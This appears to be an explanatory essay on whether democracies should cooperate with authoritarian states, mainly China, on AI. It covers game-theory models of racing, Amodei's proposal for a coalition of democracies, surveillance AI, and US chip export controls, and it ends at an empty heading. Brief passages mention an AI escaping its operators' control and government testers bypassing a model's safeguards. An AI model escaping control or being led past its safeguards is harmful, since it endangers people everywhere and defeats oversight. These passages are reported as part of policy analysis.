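# Should governments cooperate with authoritarian states on AI?

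## What cooperation on AI covers, and why rivals find it hard

Most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from companies in the United States and China. China is an authoritarian state, meaning its citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Other governments, especially the American government, therefore have to decide how far to trade, do research and make rules on AI with a state they distrust. They face a smaller version of the same decision with the Persian Gulf monarchies, which have the money and energy for large data centres.

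Opponents of cooperation argue that AI is useful for war, espionage and monitoring a population, so helping an authoritarian state with AI also helps it do those things. Supporters point to dangers that cross borders. Terrorists could use a model built anywhere to design a pathogen, and an AI system that escaped its operators' control might spread beyond the country that made it. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "cooperation" can mean either selling a chip or signing a treaty.

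### Six kinds of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "cooperation" for both coordination, in which states agree on a goal and pursue it in parallel, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. For policy, what passes between the states matters more than how closely they work, and there are six main possibilities.

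| Kind | What one state gives the other | What worries the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Selling inputs | Chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing | The buyer can train stronger models, military ones included |
| Giving access to models | Use of a finished model, or its downloadable parameters | Misuse, and copying of the model's abilities |
| Joint research | Ideas, methods, trained people | Civilian knowledge may have military uses |
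| Exchanging safety knowledge | Test results, accident warnings, methods of control | Tests can reveal secrets, and safety methods can raise capability |
| Common standards | An agreed way to test, secure or report on AI systems | The rival may shape the rules to suit its own firms |
| Binding limits | A promise to hold back | The other side may cheat |

Cooperation near the top of the table gives the other side capability directly, while cooperation near the bottom transfers little technology but depends much more on the other side's assurances.

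A government can refuse one of these and accept another, and the United States has done so for years. The Biden administration expanded its controls on chip sales to China four times. It also wrote exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In November 2024, while the chip controls were in force, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

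In an older precedent from the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the sharing to a common interest in avoiding accidental escalation and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without revealing weapons secrets. They also find that states have cooperated with rivals to make surprises less likely, by allowing each other's unarmed surveillance flights, and to share the cost of projects too expensive for one country, such as the International Space Station.

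AI safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. One standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful, so a state that shares such a technique may speed up its rival's progress. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon takes knowledge of biological weapons that no government wants to pass on. A partner who helps to build shared software could also hide a back door in it. After weighing such risks, Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check a claim without trusting the other side) than on shared infrastructure or joint testing of models.

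Ending cooperation also has drawbacks, most visibly in research. An older Brookings working paper, *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, described how the United States and China had become each other's largest partner in AI research. It took seriously the concern that this collaboration helps China overtake the democracies, or helps its police, who have used AI in the mass surveillance of the Uyghur minority. It still argued for assessing the risks of joint research rather than ending it completely, because a government that misjudges those risks can leave its own country worse off.

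A mixed policy is coherent in principle, but getting the other side to accept it is harder. The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China while calling for cooperation with China on safety. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development worldwide and wrote that this would need China's cooperation. He also asked the United States to keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and a state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook. A government that has just lost access to chips has some reason to see a proposal to slow down as another restriction.

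### Authoritarian, rival and adversary

Deciding which states are authoritarian usually means consulting an index. One of the best known comes from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts states into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them but falls short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or the fairness of the vote. An electoral democracy meets those standards. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

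By V-Dem's count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one of those states are so close to the line that measurement error could move them across it. China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are classed as closed autocracies, which nobody is likely to dispute. India, Singapore, Hungary and Ukraine are classed as electoral autocracies, which makes a simple rule harder to apply. In this edition the United States fell from liberal to electoral democracy, a category that also includes Britain and Canada. A club open only to V-Dem's liberal democracies would currently exclude all three.

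"Authoritarian" describes how a state governs at home. A "rival" is a competitor for the same lead, and can be a democracy. A government calls another state an "adversary" when it judges that the state intends to use power against it, and may drop the label when relations improve. To Washington, China looks like all three. The United Arab Emirates is authoritarian but isn't competing for the lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. V-Dem classifies Singapore as an autocracy, yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both Singaporean and British software in a pilot testing exercise.

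The three labels also support refusing different kinds of cooperation. Concern about repression is a reason to withhold surveillance tools, even from a small and friendly monarchy. Fear of losing a lead is a reason to withhold chips from whoever might catch up. Neither concern helps a government much in deciding whether to share a warning that a model has escaped control. Even a hostile state could endanger everyone if it didn't know.

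### The United States and China in late 2026

The leading models are American, by a narrow margin. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, was Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that an American model had reached 93 days earlier, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that a different index from the same testing firm ranked Kimi second, behind Claude Opus 5.5, when Moonshot announced it in October. The lags also exclude models that laboratories have not released.

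The gap is much wider in compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

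These gaps support opposite policies. The United States still has something worth withholding because it has so much more compute. But if Chinese models lag American ones by about three months, a dangerous ability that appears in an American product may well turn up soon afterwards in a Chinese model that anyone can download, and American precautions alone will not contain it.

### A game with two states

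Two governments can find it hard to hold back together even when both fear a disaster. A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two states each choose to develop AI cautiously or fast, without seeing the other's choice. If both are cautious, each gets 3. If both go fast, each gets 2. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. But if either or both go fast, there is a catastrophe with probability *p*, which reduces every payoff to zero. A state's average payoffs are therefore as follows.

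| | The other is cautious | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 3 | 1 × (1 − *p*) |
| **Fast** | 4 × (1 − *p*) | 2 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* = 0.1, a state facing a cautious rival gets 3.6 from speed and 3 from caution. Against a fast rival, it gets 1.8 from speed and 0.9 from caution. Speed is better either way, so both states race and get 1.8 each, when they could have had 3 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would gain by breaking a promise to be cautious, even if it were certain that the other would keep its own, so only an agreement with penalties would hold.

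The situation changes when *p* passes 0.25, the point at which 4 × (1 − *p*) drops below 3. At *p* = 0.3 a state facing a cautious rival gets 2.8 from racing and 3 from caution, so mutual caution is stable: neither side wants to leave it. Mutual racing is stable as well, since a state that slows down alone gets 0.7 instead of 1.4. What a state should do now depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose it thinks the other will be cautious with probability *q*. Caution pays 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) on average, speed pays 4*q*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), and caution comes out ahead when

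*q* > (1 − *p*) / 3*p*.

The more dangerous both sides believe racing to be, the less they have to trust each other. At *p* = 0.3, a state must be about 78% sure that the other will be cautious before it makes sense to be cautious itself. At *p* = 0.4 it must be 50% sure, and at *p* = 0.5 it must be 33% sure.

Both governments need to think the danger is high, because each acts on its own estimate of *p*. If Beijing puts the danger at 0.5 and Washington at 0.1, Washington will race, and Beijing, if it knows Washington's estimate, will race too, however frightened it is. If both estimates are high, each side needs less trust and has a reason to expect caution from the other. Exchanging safety knowledge is therefore more valuable than it looks, because evidence about the danger can change both governments' estimates at once.

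The United States and China show some signs of common ground on AI risks. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. A government that mentions a risk in a policy document may also still be unwilling to give anything up to reduce it.

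The main dispute is whether the real contest lies above or below the 0.25 threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) places a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) above it. The paper argues that such a race makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But a prize that large would tempt the losing side to attack first, and a system able to overpower any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The states therefore face a "trust dilemma", the form the game takes above the threshold. The paper concedes that the states' beliefs can still prevent cooperation. A government will go ahead if it sees a 10% chance of disaster from building superintelligence and a 20% chance that its rival will build it otherwise.

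### What the game leaves out

The thresholds depend on the invented payoffs. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", ABC News reported, and people who want democracies to keep a lead tend to see the prize similarly. If the payoff for racing against a cautious rival were 6 instead of 4, caution would become stable only above *p* = 0.5. A catastrophe could also be much worse than zero. If it counted as minus 10 and the other payoffs kept their original values, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build both quantities into a larger model and find more room for a mutual pause when losing the race is less harmful and losing control is more harmful.

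The game also assumes that one racing state is as dangerous as two, so a state that slows down alone does not reduce the risk. If each racing state instead added an independent risk *p*, caution would be the better choice even against a racing rival once *p* passed 0.5. This change brings the game close to the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two companies that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the leading company gets further ahead of that research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, both racing and restraint are stable, and when the risk is high, only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

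Two further difficulties appear when rivals make decisions over time rather than once and simultaneously. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can keep their progress secret for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In their cautious equilibrium, the side that is behind also keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader slows or stops. If states did the same, the United States would pause while China closed the gap, and it is hard to imagine any American president defending that policy.

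The two states in the game are identical, but in reality one is ahead. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that players took more risks when they had fallen behind. If governments behave like that, export controls that put China further behind could also make its developers less careful, which a game between identical states cannot represent.

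Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. States also have competing interests within them, and the paper points out that an American administration has to compete in domestic politics on a four-year electoral cycle. It can lose the next election over a policy that would benefit the country over twenty years.

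## The proposal that democracies should lead and set the terms

Dario Amodei has made the fullest public case for withholding AI from authoritarian states, starting almost two years before he called for a slowdown. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep adversaries from buying advanced chips or the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

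His later writing keeps this plan and adds to it. Amodei (2025), writing in The Wall Street Journal with the former White House official Matt Pottinger, urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese models stay a few months behind while China adopts AI faster and sells it more cheaply around the world. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) described the coalition in the most detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, defend each other, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression.

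In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps towards slower AI development. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei still wanted America to stay ahead, and wrote that his measures against China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

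Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will soon be capable enough to decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. Authoritarian governments would use it to repress their own people and dominate others.
3. Advanced AI depends on compute, which democracies control and can withhold.
4. The lead that results gives democracies time to make AI safe.
5. Democracies can later share the benefits with countries that accept their conditions.

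The argument also suits Anthropic's business. The company sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese companies that give theirs away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in a paper from China's Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), objected to Amodei's proposal that the law require safety testing of large models. Anthropic already pays for such tests, they argued, so the rule would cost it little but would be expensive for smaller companies, universities and open-source developers. When Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified to the Senate, he spoke of ensuring that American frontier developers,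 which include Anthropic, "remain dominant".

Anthropic's position has not always helped its business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users from its two newest models, and it had to disable them for everyone. Yao and Guo see this as a warning to companies that tie themselves to state power. In any case, a commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and outside evidence bears on several of its steps.

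### From a better model to a stronger army

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June essay, he imagined 100 million such workers, with 10 million each assigned to tasks such as military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He wrote that a country three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

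The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that military power changes hands so quickly. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he cited his own research showing that more than ten technologies with uses across the economy spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic had written that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding traced this claim to a discussion of the speed of weapons development in the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have overrated AI's role in drones. He also considers China slow to adopt technology it already has. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

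Ding's evidence is strongest for technology that militaries have to buy, learn to use and maintain, and weaker for hacking, where the model itself does the hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. A government with sole access to such a model could have used the same flaws to break into computers. Ding replied that the Firefox work also showed how well defended much of the software already was.

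AI may also spread faster than electricity did because it can help improve itself. Ding acknowledged this possibility in May, but his main evidence against it was a small OpenAI project whose engineers spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code. By September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If that continues, the history of older technologies will be a poor guide to how long a lead in AI takes to matter.

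The word "lead" is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a better model should outweigh factories, energy, engineers and alliances. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said the two countries are running different races. American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies want the most users and offer free models that are good enough for many purposes, so each country could win its own race and lose the other.

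Anthropic has a partial answer. It divides the competition into model intelligence, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability, and it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months in intelligence, but nobody has shown how much power that would bring. Even 24 months is less than the three years in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen.

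### What surveillance AI has done so far

Rulers have needed a great many people to watch and punish a whole population. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this need. It points to Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghur minority, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, tests whether such tools help a government stay in control. It matches almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras.

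It is hard to tell whether these purchases reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in areas that had not. The economists also found that in the two years after winning one of these contracts, a company produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

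These results support Amodei on repression. The tools seem to have worked, and buying them made China's AI industry more innovative, so democracies can't count on autocracy to hold Chinese companies back. However, heavily policed areas may also produce fewer news reports of protest, and a study of facial recognition can't show how much more a frontier model would add. The results also raise a difficulty for Amodei's remedy, because facial recognition needs far less compute than a frontier model, and Chinese authorities were buying it in bulk years before the United States restricted chip sales in 2022. Chip controls may prevent more extreme surveillance, but they would leave most existing surveillance in place.

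The same economists collected 1,636 AI export deals involving 136 importing countries for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). China made 250 of the deals and the United States made 215. Facial recognition was involved in 201 of the Chinese deals and 128 of the American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, although a government that was already becoming more repressive would be more likely to want surveillance AI.

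Ding is sceptical that China can spread authoritarianism in this way. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who compare the fear to the old American hope that the internet would make China democratic. The trade data fit the narrower claim that the technology helps governments that already want to repress people. Given the 128 American deals, a coalition that rejected AI-powered repression would also have to restrain its own exporters.

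*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarian rule at home doesn't show that China threatens other countries. Anthropic offers some direct evidence of military plans, noting that Chinese strategists expect AI to help their forces catch up with and eventually surpass America's, and that the army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This shows that the army is preparing for a war, as most large armies do, but it is weaker evidence that China would start one.

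### Withholding compute

Compute is easier to withhold than any other input to a frontier model. Talent and ideas cross borders, but American companies and their suppliers in a few allied democracies design and make nearly all the best chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute in Washington, quoted a former official in its testimony to a House committee (FDD, 2026). The official expects the gap between the best American and Huawei chips to grow from about five times to seventeen times by 2027. Chinese executives also complain about the shortage, and one described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge".

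China's models have nevertheless stayed close behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting restricted ones in other countries and using distillation, which is training a model on a better model's outputs. If so, democracies could withhold compute but have so far only partly done so, and the first of Anthropic's two futures depends on much stricter enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, considers strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China, and expects an outcome between the two.

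Hawks add that Beijing exploits engagement to get whatever technology it can while it builds a replacement. FDD called it a "myth" that China would become "addicted" to American chips and stop trying to make its own. This is a good argument against selling chips to gain influence, but it applies much less to exchanging accident warnings, which China couldn't use to train a better model.

### Time for safety

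Amodei has long worried that competition makes safety harder. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, he accepted a common objection to American safety laws, that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down. He concluded that the United States needed to have a lead already. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race will release models without careful testing, and that governments will hesitate to regulate them.

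It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When US government testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to want careful developers to lead, and also to share safety methods with careless ones, particularly when anyone can download their models.

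Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But a country that slows down to gain this time gives up some of its lead. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and China keeps going at full speed. If American companies stop for a year, their lead falls to six months. If they instead work at half speed for two years, they also gain a year and end up six months ahead. Each month of delay shortens the lead by a month unless China slows down too.

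An extra year or two would therefore use up the whole 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure. The 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December 2026 would provide about three months. Democracies can't use the same months of a lead both to protect themselves from China and to work on safety. This is probably the best reason for Amodei to want China's cooperation, even if the rest of his argument is right.

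Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites an older mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others. But that result is about the number of competitors, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a large lead. The experiment described earlier, in which players who had fallen behind took more risks, is more relevant.

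Anthropic also expects a large lead to make China more willing to negotiate about safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a similar view and recommends extending the lead to gain time and leverage. It also recommends work on verification. Leverage alone might persuade China to negotiate, but it wouldn't let either side check whether the other was keeping its promises.

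### Terms for outsiders

The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", as Amodei put it in June. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to contain the countries outside it.

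A small country that wants chips and medicines might accept these terms. The Chinese Communist Party would find them much harder to accept. If the results of *AI-tocracy* are right, it would have to give up a tool that helps to keep it in power. It would also have to trust the coalition to share the benefits after achieving military superiority, when democracies would no longer need anything from China and China could no longer insist on a share.

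Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, rules that stop at the coalition's border cannot contain them. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification and a body that can restrict the most dangerous systems without depending on one group of states for its legitimacy. Such a body would need the consent of governments that now distrust each other, so it would probably take longer to create than a coalition of allies. Amodei has moved some way towards the institute's position. His September plan includes global coordination, and he wrote that governments need not take the steps strictly in order, so they could approach China before the coalition exists.

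### The risk of sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* warned that the losing side in an AI race might attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that an attempt to dominate the world through AI would invite sabotage. Even a rival that was not good at AI could hack the computers that train a model, quietly corrupt the work or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side holds back from seeking dominance because it knows the other would sabotage the attempt.

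Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want the United States to compete. They favour making more chips at home and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. They object to a sprint for a monopoly on superintelligence, but Amodei could reply that his proposal is more gradual. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression.

The dangerous period comes before a large lead exists, when a rival can see it growing and still has a chance to stop it. Once established, the lead might well deter an attack. A saboteur would also have to know how far the other side has got, and a strike on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a much larger war. If AI improves steadily, a rival may never see a particular month as its last chance to act. But Amodei has told Beijing which years he considers decisive, and that he wants America's lead to widen during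 them.

### Power inside the democracies

Amodei doesn't assume that democracies would use powerful AI well. In his January essay, which Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quoted at length, he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named AI companies, by implication including his own, as the next tier of risk because they control the data centres, understand the models best and can influence many millions of users. In June he warned that an army of autonomous drones might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, making those used abroad answerable to courts and legislatures, and stopping the government from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance.

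These safeguards are mostly proposals, while Anthropic expects the decisive AI systems by 2028, so democracies could gain the lead before the safeguards are in place. The leader could also be the United States, whose own institutions are weakening and which V-Dem no longer classes as a liberal democracy. Yao and Guo at Fudan University also object that Amodei would ban these weapons only at home, although the danger they pose crosses borders.

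Supporters of the coalition can answer that voters, courts and newspapers may still correct a democratic government, and that China's rulers face no comparable check. That is a good reason to prefer a democratic lead to a Chinese one, but it does little to justify letting a few American companies, or one administration, hold that lead without strong limits. Spreading control among several democracies would help, but the US government alone issued the order that disabled Anthropic's models in June.

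### Beijing's reply

Besides complaining of fearmongering, China's foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI. On 9 September, three days before Amodei published, the commerce ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies had used distillation on an industrial scale, although *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the charge as a response to Amodei. In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality.

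Chinese commentators responded to Amodei directly in a Global Times report that People's Daily reprinted. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its chips and models and openly hoping to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei's, said a company gains importance and a higher valuation by describing its product as decisive for national security. A Global Times editorial, reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

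The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in getting chips, but Xiang's point still deserves an answer. Governments often restrict a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. But if both countries slowed down under present conditions, China would be agreeing to stay behind America in compute. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Ding sees a practical drawback too. Future agreements might rely on chips that can report how their owners use them, and China will be less willing to accept such chips after years of restrictions. He grants that the controls might still be justified, but wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

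Amodei's language may also have made agreement harder. A policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China will not negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though the study did not test political leaders. The two governments were still planning talks on frontier AI safety that month.

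Harsh words may not be the main cause of the anger. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a Chinese article that called Amodei "gentle and elegant" while discussing an earlier essay in which he warned of an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". By September the mood among Chinese engineers was very different. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a widely shared post by a DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that most online reactions supported it. In her account, the Chinese researchers who know American AI developers best are starting to conclude that those developers are motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology.

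## US limits on selling AI chips to China

The chip restrictions that anger Beijing began with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Before then, American companies could sell their best AI chips to most Chinese customers without a licence. The bureau then required one for any chip above a set level of performance and said it would refuse most applications for China. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

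Older controls mostly depended on the buyer or the purpose. The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and the new rule tightened the limits on 28 Chinese companies, universities and computing centres already on it. But the Chinese government encourages civilian and military organisations to share technology, a policy called military-civil fusion, so an exporter often can't tell where its goods will end up. The bureau therefore applied the chip limit to the whole country, so civilian buyers such as hospitals need the same licence as military ones.

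### A score for every chip

The limit depends on a score, now called total processing performance:

total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. AI models can use short, imprecise numbers, and a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when their length is halved. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out that gain. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

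If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Exporters must also use the speed for "dense" calculations. Nvidia's brochures often give a figure twice as high, which applies when the chip can skip some zeros. Nvidia's published specifications give the following scores.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | Score (speed × 8) | Compared with 4,800 | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
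|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times the limit | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About half the limit | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times the limit | 4,800 |

The H200 scores the same as the H100 because it has the same processor, and the formula doesn't include its larger, faster memory. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, although its score is only 15% as high. Training a model depends mainly on calculation, but a chip running a model for users often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 was therefore more useful for running models than its score suggests.

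### Chips built to fit under the limit

A chipmaker can lose the whole Chinese market if its chip is one point above the limit, even though bringing the chip one point below it would sacrifice almost no performance. Nvidia responded to this incentive twice.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Export Compliance Daily reported that Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, the A800 and H800, to comply. The H800 was legal even though it scored more than three times the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, and V3 was the basis for the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025.

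In October 2023 the bureau revised the formula. It dropped the test of link speed, so any data-centre chip scoring at least 4,800 needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, to catch modern chips that buyers might combine in large numbers. A data-centre chip scoring 1,600 now needed a full licence if its density was at least 5.92. Less advanced chips needed a quicker form of licence for China if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 100 chips with the new limits.

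Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its processor covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The H20 therefore needed no licence. The bureau's thresholds had in effect become the specification for Nvidia's next product, although the revision did achieve something, since a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the score of one H100.

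### Machines and foreign factories

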